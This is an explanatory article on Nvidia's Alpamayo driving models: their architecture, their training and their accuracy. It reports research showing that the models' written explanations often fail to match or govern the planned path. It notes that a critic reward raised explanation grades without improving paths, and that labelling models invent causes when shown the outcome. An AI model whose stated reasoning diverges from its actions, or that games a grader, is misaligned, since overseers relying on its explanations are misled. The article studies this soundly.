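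In August Nvidia expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. People had downloaded Alpamayo models more than 600,000 times by August, but Marco Pavone, who directs Nvidia's research on automated driving, cautioned against treating downloads as confirmed use in production cars. The first such cars may well be Level 2 cars sold to private buyers, who will still be the drivers. If they arrive in early 2027, Nvidia will have at most about six months of experience with its distilled models in customers' cars before Uber's service is due to start in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

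## How the Alpamayo model turns camera video into a planned path

In an example recording that Nvidia supplies with Alpamayo, a car passes a construction zone where traffic cones stick out into its lane. The model writes "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones" and plans a path slightly to the left. It first converts the camera images into a form that a language model can process, then writes the explanation, and then uses a second, smaller network to calculate how the car should move. *Alpamayo-R1* describes this design, and Nvidia kept its main parts in versions 1.5 and 2 Super.

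### From video to tokens

Version 1.5 normally takes in four images, a tenth of a second apart, from each of four cameras, according to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). Two cameras face ahead, one with a wide view and one with a telephoto view, and the other two cover the left and right. The model also takes in the car's last 16 positions and orientations, which cover about a second and a half, and optional text such as a navigation instruction.

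The software first shrinks each image from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 576 by 320, which leaves few pixels for distant objects. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away takes up about 0.6 degrees of the view. In the shrunken image, that is about three pixels from the wide camera, which covers 120 degrees, and about eleven from the telephoto camera, which covers 30 degrees. The model therefore probably relies on the telephoto camera for detail far ahead, but that camera does not cover distant pedestrians off to the side.

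The model's visual memory also lasts less than half a second. If a child walks behind a parked van and stays hidden for two seconds, none of the 16 images will show the child. Other software in the car would have to keep track of the child, or the model would have to slow the car simply because a van can hide people.

Alpamayo converts images into tokens, much as language models do with text. An image token is a list of numbers that summarises one small area of a picture. In the example in *Alpamayo-R1*, an image is 448 pixels wide and 280 high. The encoder cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 32 columns and 20 rows, or 640 squares. It then halves the resolution in each direction, leaving 16 columns and 10 rows, or 160 tokens.

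The number of tokens grows with every camera. Seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for each moment, and four moments would produce 4,480. The language model has to process all of them before it generates its first word.

Nvidia's researchers therefore added support for an encoding that all the cameras share. It represents the space around the car as a triplane, which is three flat grids at right angles to each other. The horizontal grid has 96 by 96 cells, and the two upright grids have 96 by 48. Cutting the grids into squares of 8 by 8 cells gives 144 tokens for the horizontal grid and 72 for each upright one, or 288 in total. This total doesn't depend on the number of cameras or the resolution of their images. For seven cameras, it is about a quarter of the 1,120 tokens.

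Another encoder, Flex, also compresses across time, because an image is often nearly identical to the one taken a tenth of a second earlier. In a test with four cameras, Flex used 8 tokens per image, and the path error was 2% lower than with 160. The triplane encoder used 45 tokens per image in its most compressed setting and raised the error by 4%. So planning an ordinary path seems to need only a small part of the information that 160 tokens can hold. However, the average path error would barely change if the compression occasionally lost a small, important object. The researchers kept the 160-token method as the default because the best choice depends on the number of cameras and the length of the video history.

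### Writing the explanation

The image tokens, the motion history and any text go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia trained to answer questions about physical scenes. Cosmos-Reason outputs text, unlike the Cosmos video generators that share its brand name. It is the backbone of Alpamayo and makes up 8.2 billion of the roughly 10.5 billion parameters in version 1.5.

The backbone generates its explanation one token at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software picks one. In Nvidia's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super, the choice is partly random, so the same video can produce different explanations on different runs.

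Nvidia calls the explanation a Chain of Causation and trained the model to limit it to at most one decision about speed, at most one about the car's sideways position, and only causes that are already visible. Nvidia's researchers defined seven speed decisions, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight sideways ones, such as changing lanes or pulling over. In the construction zone, the decision is the nudge and the cause is the cones. "Be careful near the roadworks" would not qualify, because it doesn't specify what the car will do.

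The steps always run in the same order, from images to motion history to explanation to path. Each part can depend on the parts before it but not on those after it, so the model can't write an explanation to justify a path it has already produced. This order allows the explanation to influence the path but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### From random numbers to controls

"Nudge to the left" doesn't specify how far the car should move or when, so a second network, called the action expert, produces the exact numbers. It has 2.3 billion parameters and outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, which is one divided by the radius of the turn.

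The action expert reuses the backbone's processing of the images instead of repeating it. For every token, each layer of the backbone calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key is used to work out how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value is the information passed on to them. The backbone stores its keys and values so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word. The action expert reads the same store, which covers the images, the car's motion and the explanation, so it can use the part of the image showing the cones as well as the word "left".

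The expert produces its numbers by flow matching, a method that starts with random noise and gradually changes it into a plausible set of controls. To train it, engineers take the 64 pairs from a recorded human drive, which are 128 numbers in all. Call this list A, and call a list of 128 random numbers ε. The engineers mix the two:

Aₜ = t × A + (1 − t) × ε

When t is 0, the mixture is pure noise, and when t is 1, it is the recorded drive. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the backbone's stored keys and values. The target it has to predict is

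A − ε

which is the direction from the noise to the human driver's controls. Training reduces the difference between the network's prediction and this target.

On the road, there is no recorded answer. The expert starts with fresh noise, predicts the direction, which we can call d, and takes a small step:

new list = current list + 0.1 × d

It does this ten times, with a new prediction at each step. Suppose one of the 128 numbers starts at 1.2 and should end at 0.2. The correct direction is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, so each step subtracts 0.1. The number is 1.1 after the first step and 0.2 after the tenth.

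The network needs several steps because a scene often has more than one reasonable path, so it can't always know the correct direction at the start. If there is an obstacle in the middle of a wide lane, for example, half the recorded drivers may have passed it on the left and half on the right. When the mixture is pure noise, the network can't tell which group the example came from, so its best prediction is the average of the two paths, which leads straight into the obstacle. With small steps, the list begins to lean towards one side, and later predictions push it further that way. Different starting noise can therefore give different paths for the same scene.

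Each step also takes time. In the 99-millisecond test, Nvidia's researchers used five larger steps instead of ten and reported that this barely affected performance. Ten steps would have brought the total to about 108 milliseconds, slightly over their limit for real-time driving. The model Nvidia released is far slower. z-lab, an outside group that works on speeding it up, reports on its page *Alpamayo R1 10B* that the model takes 704 milliseconds per plan on what appears to be the same kind of graphics card, or 155 with the group's own software. This is further evidence that the 99 milliseconds came from a smaller model.

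### Why training uses a second format

The backbone also learns to produce a cruder version of the path itself. Engineers divide the possible accelerations and curvatures into equally spaced bins and give each bin its own token, much like a word. The 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values become 128 tokens, which follow the explanation.

This format lets engineers train the backbone on explanations and paths together, because both are tokens to predict. It also suits reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. This requires knowing how probable each answer was. Engineers can calculate that for a string of tokens by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens, but it is harder to calculate for a path made by flow matching.

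The tokens work less well for driving because the bins round off the control values and the backbone generates the tokens one at a time. This sequential generation is why the token-by-token version was so slow in the timing test.

*Alpamayo-R1* also compares the two approaches on comfort. Acceleration stayed within a comfortable range in 97% of the paths planned with flow matching, compared with 44% of those a second model wrote as tokens. The second model compressed each path into only six tokens, which may explain some of the roughness, so the result doesn't show how comfortable a 128-token path would be.

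When engineers train the action expert, they prevent its errors from changing the backbone. This protects the backbone's language and visual skills. It also means the backbone doesn't learn directly from mistakes in the controls the car will use.

### From controls to a path

The software turns accelerations and curvatures into positions on the road using the unicycle model, which treats the car as a single point with a speed and a heading. In the equations below, v is the speed in metres per second, θ is the heading in radians, and x and y are the car's position. The controls are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, and a prime (′) marks the value a tenth of a second later.

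| Quantity | Value after 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|
| Speed | v′ = v + 0.1a |
| Heading | θ′ = θ + κ(0.1v + 0.005a) |
| Forward position | x′ = x + 0.05(v cos θ + v′ cos θ′) |
| Sideways position | y′ = y + 0.05(v sin θ + v′ sin θ′) |

The bracketed expression in the heading equation is the distance the car covers during the step, so the change in heading is curvature times distance. The position equations use the average of the old and new velocities.

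For example, a car travelling at a steady 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a curvature of 0.02 per metre is following a turn with a radius of 50 metres. In each 0.1-second step, it covers one metre and its heading changes by 0.02 radians. After one second, it has turned 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. If the turn is to the left, the car ends up about 9.9 metres forward and one metre to the left of where it started. If it had been braking at 2 metres per second squared, it would have covered only 9 metres and turned about 10.3 degrees.

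To get past the cones, the car has to move over and then straighten up. It could do this with a curvature of 0.01 to the left for one second and 0.01 to the right for the next. At 10 metres per second, the car turns just under 6 degrees to the left and then back. After 20 metres, it is about a metre further left and parallel to the road again.

A network that predicted positions directly could produce a path that no car could follow. For a car moving a metre per step, it might put one point half a metre to the left and the next one back in line. The unicycle model makes the car travel in the direction it is pointing and lets its heading change only while it is moving. If the speed and acceleration are both zero, none of the four values changes, whatever curvature the expert outputs, so a stopped car can't slide sideways or spin on the spot.

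Nvidia describes the resulting paths as "dynamically feasible", but the equations allow some that a real car couldn't drive. A curvature of 0.2 per metre gives a turn with a radius of 5 metres, which is about as tight as a car can manage at parking speed. At 10 metres per second, the same turn would need a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity, and ordinary tyres would lose grip well before that. The equations don't account for grip, kerbs or other cars, so the model has to learn about these in training, and other software has to catch its mistakes.

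Another reason Nvidia's researchers avoided predicting positions was that noise in the position data often made training less reliable. The noise affects controls too. If one recorded position is wrong by 5 centimetres, the speed calculated over a tenth of a second is wrong by 0.5 metres per second, and the acceleration can be wrong by 5 metres per second squared, the equivalent of hard braking. The researchers therefore penalise jitter when choosing controls that closely fit the recorded path.

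The finished plan is a list of 64 positions and orientations. A separate controller works out how to steer, accelerate and brake to follow it, and usually smooths it a little more.

### Versions 1, 1.5 and 2 Super

Nvidia released the first model on 3 December 2025, according to Nvidia's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), and renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January. Its most serious limitation for a taxi was that it couldn't take a route as input. It could plan a plausible path through a junction, but nobody could tell it to turn left to reach the passenger's destination. Nvidia's developer guide, *Alpamayo 1*, explains that the research team had experimented with route information but left it out of the release. The released model also hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning described in the paper. The guide warns that the model is "not a fully fledged driving stack" because it lacks important sensor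 inputs, backup safety mechanisms and testing to automotive standards.

Nvidia announced version 1.5 on 16 March 2026, the same day as the Uber plan, and released it three days later. Developers can now steer its planning with an instruction such as "turn left in 200m", according to Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). The model can also answer questions about a scene, and Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train it. It accepts different numbers of cameras, but Nvidia trained it mostly on the standard four-camera arrangement and tested it only on that, so a carmaker with a different arrangement would have to do its own testing.

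Nvidia (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super on 1 June and released it on 4 August. The model has 34 billion parameters (the June announcement gave the total as 32 billion). The backbone, which interprets and describes the scene, has 32 billion of them. The action expert, which calculates the controls, still has 2.3 billion, so nearly all the growth was in the backbone.

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
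|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 3 December 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Backbone | 8.2 billion parameters | 8.2 billion | 32 billion |
| Action expert | 2.3 billion parameters | 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Cameras | Four | Four by default, number can vary | Up to seven, all round the car |
| Route instructions | No | Yes, as text | Yes, as text |
| High-level actions | No | No | Yes |

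The view to the sides and rear should help with lane changes, where a fast car coming up from behind may matter more than anything ahead. In Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the examples Nvidia has checked use six cameras. But the configuration Nvidia published for simulated driving uses only four, none facing backwards, so developers who use it unchanged won't learn whether the rear view makes the car drive better.

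The same configuration gives the model its route only in words. A phrase like "turn left in 200m" may be ambiguous where two side streets are close together or where the car must choose between two turning lanes. Robotaxi developers would therefore have to make the instructions very precise or add another way to supply the route. Nvidia includes an optional setting that gives navigation instructions more influence, but it requires two graphics processors with at least 70 GB of memory each, more than the car's two Thor computers have.

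Alpamayo 2 Super can also output a high-level action, such as yield, stop or change lanes. A conventional planning module could then work out the path from that action. Engineers will need to check the action against the model's own planned path for contradictions, because in Nvidia's sample code the two come from separate runs of the model, each with its own explanation. One run could produce "yield" while the other produces a path that keeps going.

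### Licences

Nvidia at first allowed only non-commercial use of Alpamayo 1, although companies could ask for a commercial licence. In August 2026, Nvidia extended OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, to the whole Alpamayo family then available. Companies can now modify and redistribute the models, use them in commercial products, and put distilled versions in cars without asking Nvidia. The licence places no conditions on the models' output. Anyone who redistributes the models must include the licence and the notices of origin, and the licence ends in certain cases of patent or copyright litigation.

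The data is much less open. Nvidia keeps the full set of training recordings private and publishes a separate collection of 1,700 hours. According to Nvidia's fact sheet, the licence for that collection expires 12 months after the first download, forbids redistribution and allows use only for developing automated driving with Nvidia technology. Another company could therefore adapt Alpamayo for its own robotaxis but could not retrain it from scratch on the same recordings. Uber's competitors can use the published models on the same terms as Uber, so any advantage for Uber's fleet would have to come from the rest of DRIVE AV or from data that Nvidia and Uber keep private.

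## How Alpamayo is trained and how accurate its planned paths are

Alpamayo learns from recordings that show which path each human driver took but not why, so Nvidia had to add written explanations before it could train a model to produce them. Nvidia trained versions 1 and 1.5 on 80,000 hours of driving video and about 3 million explanations, according to its August fact sheet. It trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million explanations.

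### Labelling the recordings

Other groups had already attached explanations to driving videos, but *Alpamayo-R1* describes several faults in those explanations. Some were too vague to match any particular path. Others cited sunny weather or a wide road, which didn't affect what the driver did. Some explained an action by something that hadn't happened yet, because the labellers had often watched the whole video. Nvidia designed the Chain of Causation format to avoid these faults.

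Nvidia's researchers start labelling by choosing 20-second clips in which the driver makes a clear decision, leaving out those in which little happens. They look for eleven kinds of situation where the driver reacts to something, such as a car cutting in, and five where the driver is watching or preparing, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes.

They then choose a keyframe, the instant the explanation applies to. For a reaction, this is usually half a second before the car starts to slow down or move over. If the driver stops for a traffic light, the keyframe can't be earlier than the moment the light turns yellow or red. Otherwise the braking could be labeled as a response to a light that was still green.

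A human labeller first goes through the two seconds before the keyframe and notes anything that might affect the driving, such as a pedestrian, a cone or a lane marking. The labeller then watches the six seconds after it, picks the driver's first decision from the closed list of speed and sideways decisions, and writes an explanation using only the causes already noted, plus any route instruction or traffic rule that applies. The most immediate cause takes priority, so if the car is third in the queue at a red light, the labeller should cite the stopped car ahead and not the light. A second person checks every label, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20% of them.

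In one labelled example, the car comes to an all-way stop. According to the label, the car is slowing and waiting because of the all-way stop, and will probably proceed after yielding to a black SUV from the left and a white car from the right, both going straight. The decision is to stop, and the causes are the sign and the two vehicles. The format doesn't really call for the prediction that the car will proceed. Alpamayo's explanation of this scene cites the stop sign, the SUV and a white pickup truck.

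People write or verify about a tenth of the labels. Nvidia's researchers used large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 for the rest. Software finds the keyframes by detecting changes in the car's motion, such as from a steady speed to braking. The labelling model then receives the video at two frames a second and the car's recorded movements, and produces the decision, the causes and the explanation. The first Alpamayo models relied mainly on these automatic labels, and the researchers planned to add more training on human labels later.

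To check the automatic labels, the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, such as whether the stated cause explains the decision. Its answers agreed with human judgments 92% of the time. Chain of Causation labels scored 132.8% higher on this test than free-form explanations, but that relative figure doesn't show how many labels are right. GPT-5 was also grading the kind of label it had written itself, so it could easily overlook the same mistakes when grading that it missed when labeling.

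Outsiders can't check much of this. Nvidia has published 2,077 human-verified labels for training and validation, which is less than 0.1% of the number it used for versions 1 and 1.5.

### Explanations written with hindsight

The automatic labeller has access to the six seconds after the keyframe when it names the decision. It needs them because the video up to the keyframe often leaves several sensible actions open, and the label has to match what the driver did. But a model that already has the outcome may make up a cause to fit it.

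Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), using 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. They had a large model, Qwen3.5, explain each scene twice, using prompts that were identical except that one also listed the car's recorded positions over the next five seconds. Two people then rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them.

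The raters found a serious fabrication in 50% of the explanations written with the future path and 29% of those written without it. In one case, the model cited a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't there. When the raters compared the two explanations of a scene side by side, they preferred the one written without the path in 121 of 200 judgments and the one written with it in 48, with 31 ties.

The difference is probably too large to be chance, although Huang and colleagues picked difficult scenes and were proposing a training method that hides the future path. The 29% is also worrying, because a very large model often invented something important in these scenes even without seeing the future path.

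Nvidia's labelling has some protection against hindsight. Its researchers instruct the labelling model to take causes from the two seconds before the keyframe and to use the later video for the decision, whereas Huang and colleagues' model had the future path in its prompt from the start. The keyframe also comes just before the action, when the real cause is usually visible. However, the labelling model then ranks the causes and drops those it judges irrelevant. It knows the outcome by then, so hindsight could still affect which causes it keeps.

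Telling a labelling model to ignore the future is also a weaker safeguard than withholding future frames from it. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Chain of Causation format to roadworks and gave its labelling model no future frames while it identified causes. The model still received some information about the future, because it was given the decision and a list of objects "on the path", which the researchers had worked out from the recorded future path.

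Nvidia has released its automatic labeller, and users can choose which model it runs on. An outside group could therefore repeat Huang and colleagues' experiment with the labeller, which would provide much better evidence about Alpamayo's own labels.

### Three stages of training

Alpamayo's backbone, Cosmos-Reason, learns from 3.7 million questions and answers before driving training begins. In the first stage of driving training, the backbone and the action expert learn from recorded drives how to plan paths.

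The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on the Chain of Causation data. The model receives the video and learns to reproduce the labelled explanation followed by the human driver's path. Training reduces the average of

−log π(explanation, path | video and past motion)

where π is the probability the model gives to that explanation and path. The less likely the model was to produce the labelled answer, the larger this number is.

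Because the model learns by imitation in this stage, it also learns the labels' mistakes and can pick up plausible phrases without checking them against the images. In one example, a model's output after the second stage described following a red car on a wet road but overlooked the construction barriers beside it. After the third stage, the output included the traffic cones and described the car nudging right to avoid the barriers.

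Imitation may also weaken a model's general vision skills. Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's driving answers, and its average score on 12 general vision tests fell from 54.8% to between 49.8% and 51.8%, depending on the version. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the average rose slightly, to 56.1%. Alpamayo is a different model, but the argument that it can handle rare driving situations depends on its general knowledge, so a similar loss would weaken that argument.

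The third stage is reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces a group of answers, each consisting of an explanation and a path. Software gives every answer a reward and compares it with the group's average. If answer i has reward rᵢ and the average is r̄, its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The software turns the advantages into weights:

wᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ)

The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the best answers. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and β is 1. The advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the weights are about 7%, 20%, 20% and 53%. If all four rewards were equal, each weight would be 25%, and training would not favour any answer over the others.

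Training then minimises

L = −E[wᵢ × (log π(answer i) − λ × KL)]

where E is the average over answers sampled from the model. The first term makes heavily weighted answers more likely. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, typically the one from the end of the second stage, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model might exploit quirks in the rewards and forget how to write or drive normally.

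### What the third stage rewards

One reward comes from a critic, a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, which grades the explanation from 0 to 5. The critic receives the latest camera images, the explanation and the label. A 5 means the decision and causes fully match the label, a 3 means the decision is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 means the explanation is unrelated to the label or contradicts it. The quality of the labels therefore also matters here, because if a label contains an invented sign, an explanation that correctly leaves it out may get a lower grade.

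The model earns a reward when its text matches its planned path. Software converts the path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the action described in the text. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the software can't interpret the text. If a model wrote that it was stopping for a red light and its planned path included braking, it could earn the reward even if the light were green.

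The last reward is for the quality of the path, and it penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions with obstacles and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration).

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing, so the researchers use only some of the data. About half of the scenes they use are those where the model's preferences differ most from the rewards, and the rest are chosen at random.

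They tested the rewards on a half-billion-parameter model, measuring the most likely of six answers for each scene:

| Training | Path error | Critic's grade | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Plus critic | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Plus critic and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

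With only the critic's reward, the explanations got much better grades, but the path error rose slightly and the text matched the path less often. A model can therefore learn to write better explanations without planning better paths. Adding the matching reward raised the matching rate and reduced the path error to 9% below its starting value. The lower path error is fairly strong evidence that the matching reward helps, because this version was not rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path. The higher grades and matching rates are weaker evidence because training rewarded them directly.

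### How to read the path error

Most of Nvidia's accuracy figures are open-loop results, which compare a plan with a recorded drive. The usual measure is minADE6, the minimum average displacement error over six plans for the same scene. Kim and colleagues used this best-of-six error for their pruned models. If a plan is 0.2 metres from the recorded position at the first point, 0.8 at the second and 1.7 at the third, its average displacement error is 0.9 metres. If six plans have errors of 3.0, 2.5, 0.9, 4.0, 2.2 and 1.8 metres, minADE6 is 0.9 metres, although the average error is 2.4 metres.

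A car on the road has to follow one path and can't know which of the six is closest to what a human would have done. Scoring only the best of the six therefore makes the planning look more accurate than it is, though it is still useful for comparing models because it doesn't lower a model's score for considering several reasonable paths. In the reward experiment above, the most likely path was off by about 2 metres, while the best of six from a similar half-billion-parameter model was off by less than 1 metre.

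A small path error doesn't guarantee safety. Planning to pass a cyclist 30 centimetres too close barely changes the average error. A safe plan can also have a large error, for example when the car waits behind a bus that the human driver overtook.

### How much the explanations help

Nvidia's researchers trained three versions of a half-billion-parameter model on the Chain of Causation clips. One produced only a path, another listed simple actions such as "steer left" before the path, and the third wrote an explanation first. All three received the route. The researchers tested them on recordings from areas left out of the training data. The table gives their minADE6 over six seconds.

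| Output | Ordinary cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Simple actions, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Explanation, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

The model that wrote explanations had an error 5% lower than the path-only model in ordinary cases and 13% lower in hard ones. This fits Nvidia's argument that reasoning helps most in unusual situations. But about half of the improvement in hard cases came just from listing simple actions. Listing actions may help because it commits the model to one course, such as braking, before it plans the details.

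The benefit is also smaller in the part of the path the car will drive first. Over the first three seconds of the hard cases, the error fell by 2.5 centimetres, from 0.315 to 0.290 metres. A car that replans several times a second never drives most of the later part of a plan. Still, a plan that goes wrong after five seconds may mean the model has misunderstood the scene.

Giving the model the route reduced its error much more than having it write explanations. In ordinary cases, the version with explanations had an error of 0.955 metres without the route and 0.794 metres with it, an improvement of 16 centimetres, compared with 4 from the explanations. This is unsurprising, because even a perfect driver can't know which way to go at a junction without the route.

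### Little gain from a larger model

For the models it has released, Nvidia reports these results on difficult recordings and on two tests of the models' text:

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 10 billion | About 10 billion | 34 billion |
| minADE6 over 6.4 seconds | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Nvidia's reasoning benchmark | Not listed | 0.414 | 0.433 |
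| LingoQA, questions about driving scenes | Not listed | 74.2 | 79.2 |

The path error fell by 25% from version 1 to version 1.5, with no increase in model size. Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning and route instructions, which probably explain much of the improvement. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as version 1.5 and was trained on 44% more hours of video, but its error is only 5 millimetres lower.

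Nvidia may not have used the same test for both versions. It tested Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 difficult samples, but a user's question on Nvidia's page for version 1.5 refers to a test on 937. If the later set is harder, the larger model may have improved more than the figures show. The result for version 1.5 looks plausible, since it lies between the errors Kim and colleagues measured for the unpruned model on general clips and on unusual ones.

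Earlier experiments had suggested diminishing returns from more data. With a half-billion-parameter model, increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut the error by 13%, but going from 500,000 to 2 million cut it by less than 1%, from 0.880 to 0.874 metres. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so the model had less time to learn from each segment in the larger sets. Making the model larger still helped in these experiments, as a seven-billion-parameter model had 11% less error than a half-billion-parameter one. Best-of-six error may also be approaching a floor, because two good drivers would not take exactly the same path. Alpamayo 2 Super does score somewhat higher than version 1.5 in simulated driving, which is a different measure from best-of-six error.

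The larger model improved more at answering questions about driving scenes. On LingoQA, it came first among the 37 models Nvidia evaluated. On Nvidia's reasoning benchmark, which uses scenes unlike those in the training data, it scored 0.433, below the 0.502 scored by OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5. Nvidia also states that Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first on all the driving benchmarks it evaluated, which can be true only if GPT-5.5 is excluded. GPT-5.5 can't replace a driving model, but its higher score suggests that training on millions of driving explanations has not made Alpamayo better than a strong general model at explaining unfamiliar scenes. This could limit how much the explanations help in rare driving situations.

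Alpamayo 2 Super is also weaker on speed than on steering. Nvidia measured how well the model's high-level actions overlapped with the correct ones, where 100 is a perfect match. It scored 74.6 for sideways actions and 61.9 for speed.

### Tests by other groups

Alpamayo writes its explanation before it plans a path, and Huang and colleagues found some support for that order in other models. They gave a model a driving scene and six possible paths, one of which was close to the human driver's. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly 28% of the time when it received the scene and paths together, compared with 17% for random guessing. When it had to commit to a decision before receiving the paths, it was right 57% of the time. A smaller model improved from 34% to 66%. These gains required no extra training, although choosing from six paths is much easier than planning one from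 scratch.

Jiang and colleagues, at Peking University and the carmaker Xiaomi, tested the Chain of Causation method on roadworks. They used another eight-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of Alpamayo. They trained it on 801 clips from ROADWork, a public collection of roadworks videos, and tested it on 110 others. The model planned paths of 15 points over six seconds. The error is measured in pixels because the recorded paths are marked on the image rather than on a map.

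| Training | Average path error | Planned paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 pixels | 14.7% |
| Plus explanation | 11.87 pixels | 12.3% |
| Plus explanation and named action | 11.01 pixels | 11.5% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 10.68 pixels | 7.0% |

Explanations alone reduced the path error by only 2%. Jiang and colleagues' main figure, a 9% reduction, also includes the effect of having the model name one of five steering actions, such as "steer left". As in Nvidia's experiment, a few words about what the car will do seem to account for much of the improvement. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test the named action without an explanation, so the two may work better together. Explanations had a larger effect on the share of paths that hit an obstacle, reducing it by about a sixth.

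The reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model only for answers in the right format whose named action matched the path. Accuracy and obstacle avoidance both improved, although neither was directly rewarded. This supports Nvidia's use of a matching reward, and the evidence is useful because it comes from a different team using a different model and different data.

Better labels also made the planned paths more accurate. Without a list of detected objects, the labelling model tended to write generic phrases such as "a construction zone ahead". When Jiang and colleagues supplied the list, its explanations referred to particular cones and barriers, and the path error of the model they trained with named actions fell from 11.37 to 11.01 pixels. Reinforcement learning partly made up for weaker labels. A model trained on labels from GPT-5.2 had an error 4.9% lower than one trained on labels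 from a smaller open model before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% lower afterwards.

General-purpose models did badly without this training. GPT-5.2 had an error of 16.09 pixels, and 17% of its paths hit an obstacle. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse than the eight-billion-parameter one. These models could recognise the cones but often planned poor paths around them.

After training, 7% of the planned paths still hit something. This isn't a crash rate, because a real car would replan many times in six seconds and could have a separate system to brake for obstacles. But the test was relatively easy, because the model had trained on clips from every city in it. A robotaxi service entering a new city would face roadworks on streets its model had never trained on.

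## Whether Alpamayo's written reasoning governs how it drives

Nvidia presents Alpamayo's explanations as a way for people to check its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* says the advantages of reasoning in text include human-readable reasons and possible safety cross-checks while the car is moving. If a car's log says "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", an engineer can rely on that sentence only if the planned path had the car slowing down, a different sentence would have led to a different path, and a pedestrian was there and was the reason for slowing.

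A model may meet only some of these conditions. For example, its text could describe the path accurately without affecting it, or could control the car even when it describes a pedestrian who isn't there. Five groups outside Nvidia published relevant experiments in 2026, and four of those groups tested Alpamayo.

### Nvidia's 37% figure

Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. This is a relative gain, from a matching rate of 62% to 85% at best in Nvidia's experiment with different rewards. About one explanation in seven still didn't match, even though training had rewarded matching. The figure also doesn't apply to the released version of R1, which had no reinforcement learning.

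Nvidia's rules for comparing text and path can detect whether the two agree, but not whether the text affected the path. They may also be poor at detecting agreement. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) rebuilt the rules from Nvidia's description and compared the results with human judgments of 100 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. The rules caught 9 of the 26 mismatches that people found, and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 pairs that matched.

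The rebuilt rules would put the overall matching rate at 78%, close to the human figure of 74%, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The reconstruction may be worse than Nvidia's original. But if the original has similar faults, Nvidia's average could be about right even though training often rewarded the wrong answers.

### How often the path matches the text

Yu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from version 1.5 as it drove in AlpaSim, Nvidia's simulator, which uses scenes rebuilt from real recordings. They first judged each explanation without looking at the path and rejected 50 as unreliable, mostly because the images didn't support what the text cited. In 74 of the remaining 100 pairs, the path matched the stated manoeuvre. So only 49% of the 150 pairs had both a reliable explanation and a path that matched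 it.

The researchers chose scenes for variety, so this isn't the rate for everyday driving. One person labelled most of the pairs. The explanations were much better for routine driving, with 61 of 75 sound when the car was keeping its lane but only 16 of 42 when it was changing lanes.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, got a much worse result for steering. They ran several models on 349 recorded driving events and, in scenes where the text committed to left or right, checked whether the planned path ended on that side. It did in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for version 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for R1, both close to chance. For AutoVLA, a driving model from another group, it did in 66 of 74 scenes (89%) from the same recordings.

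Bends in the road can distort this test, because Manalu and colleagues judged left and right by the path's endpoint and describe no correction for the road's shape. Many of Alpamayo's sideways decisions are nudges of a metre or so. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, and over that distance a bend with a radius of 1.4 kilometres shifts the endpoint by about 1.5 metres. Few drivers would notice such a bend, but it is enough to cancel out a nudge in the other direction.

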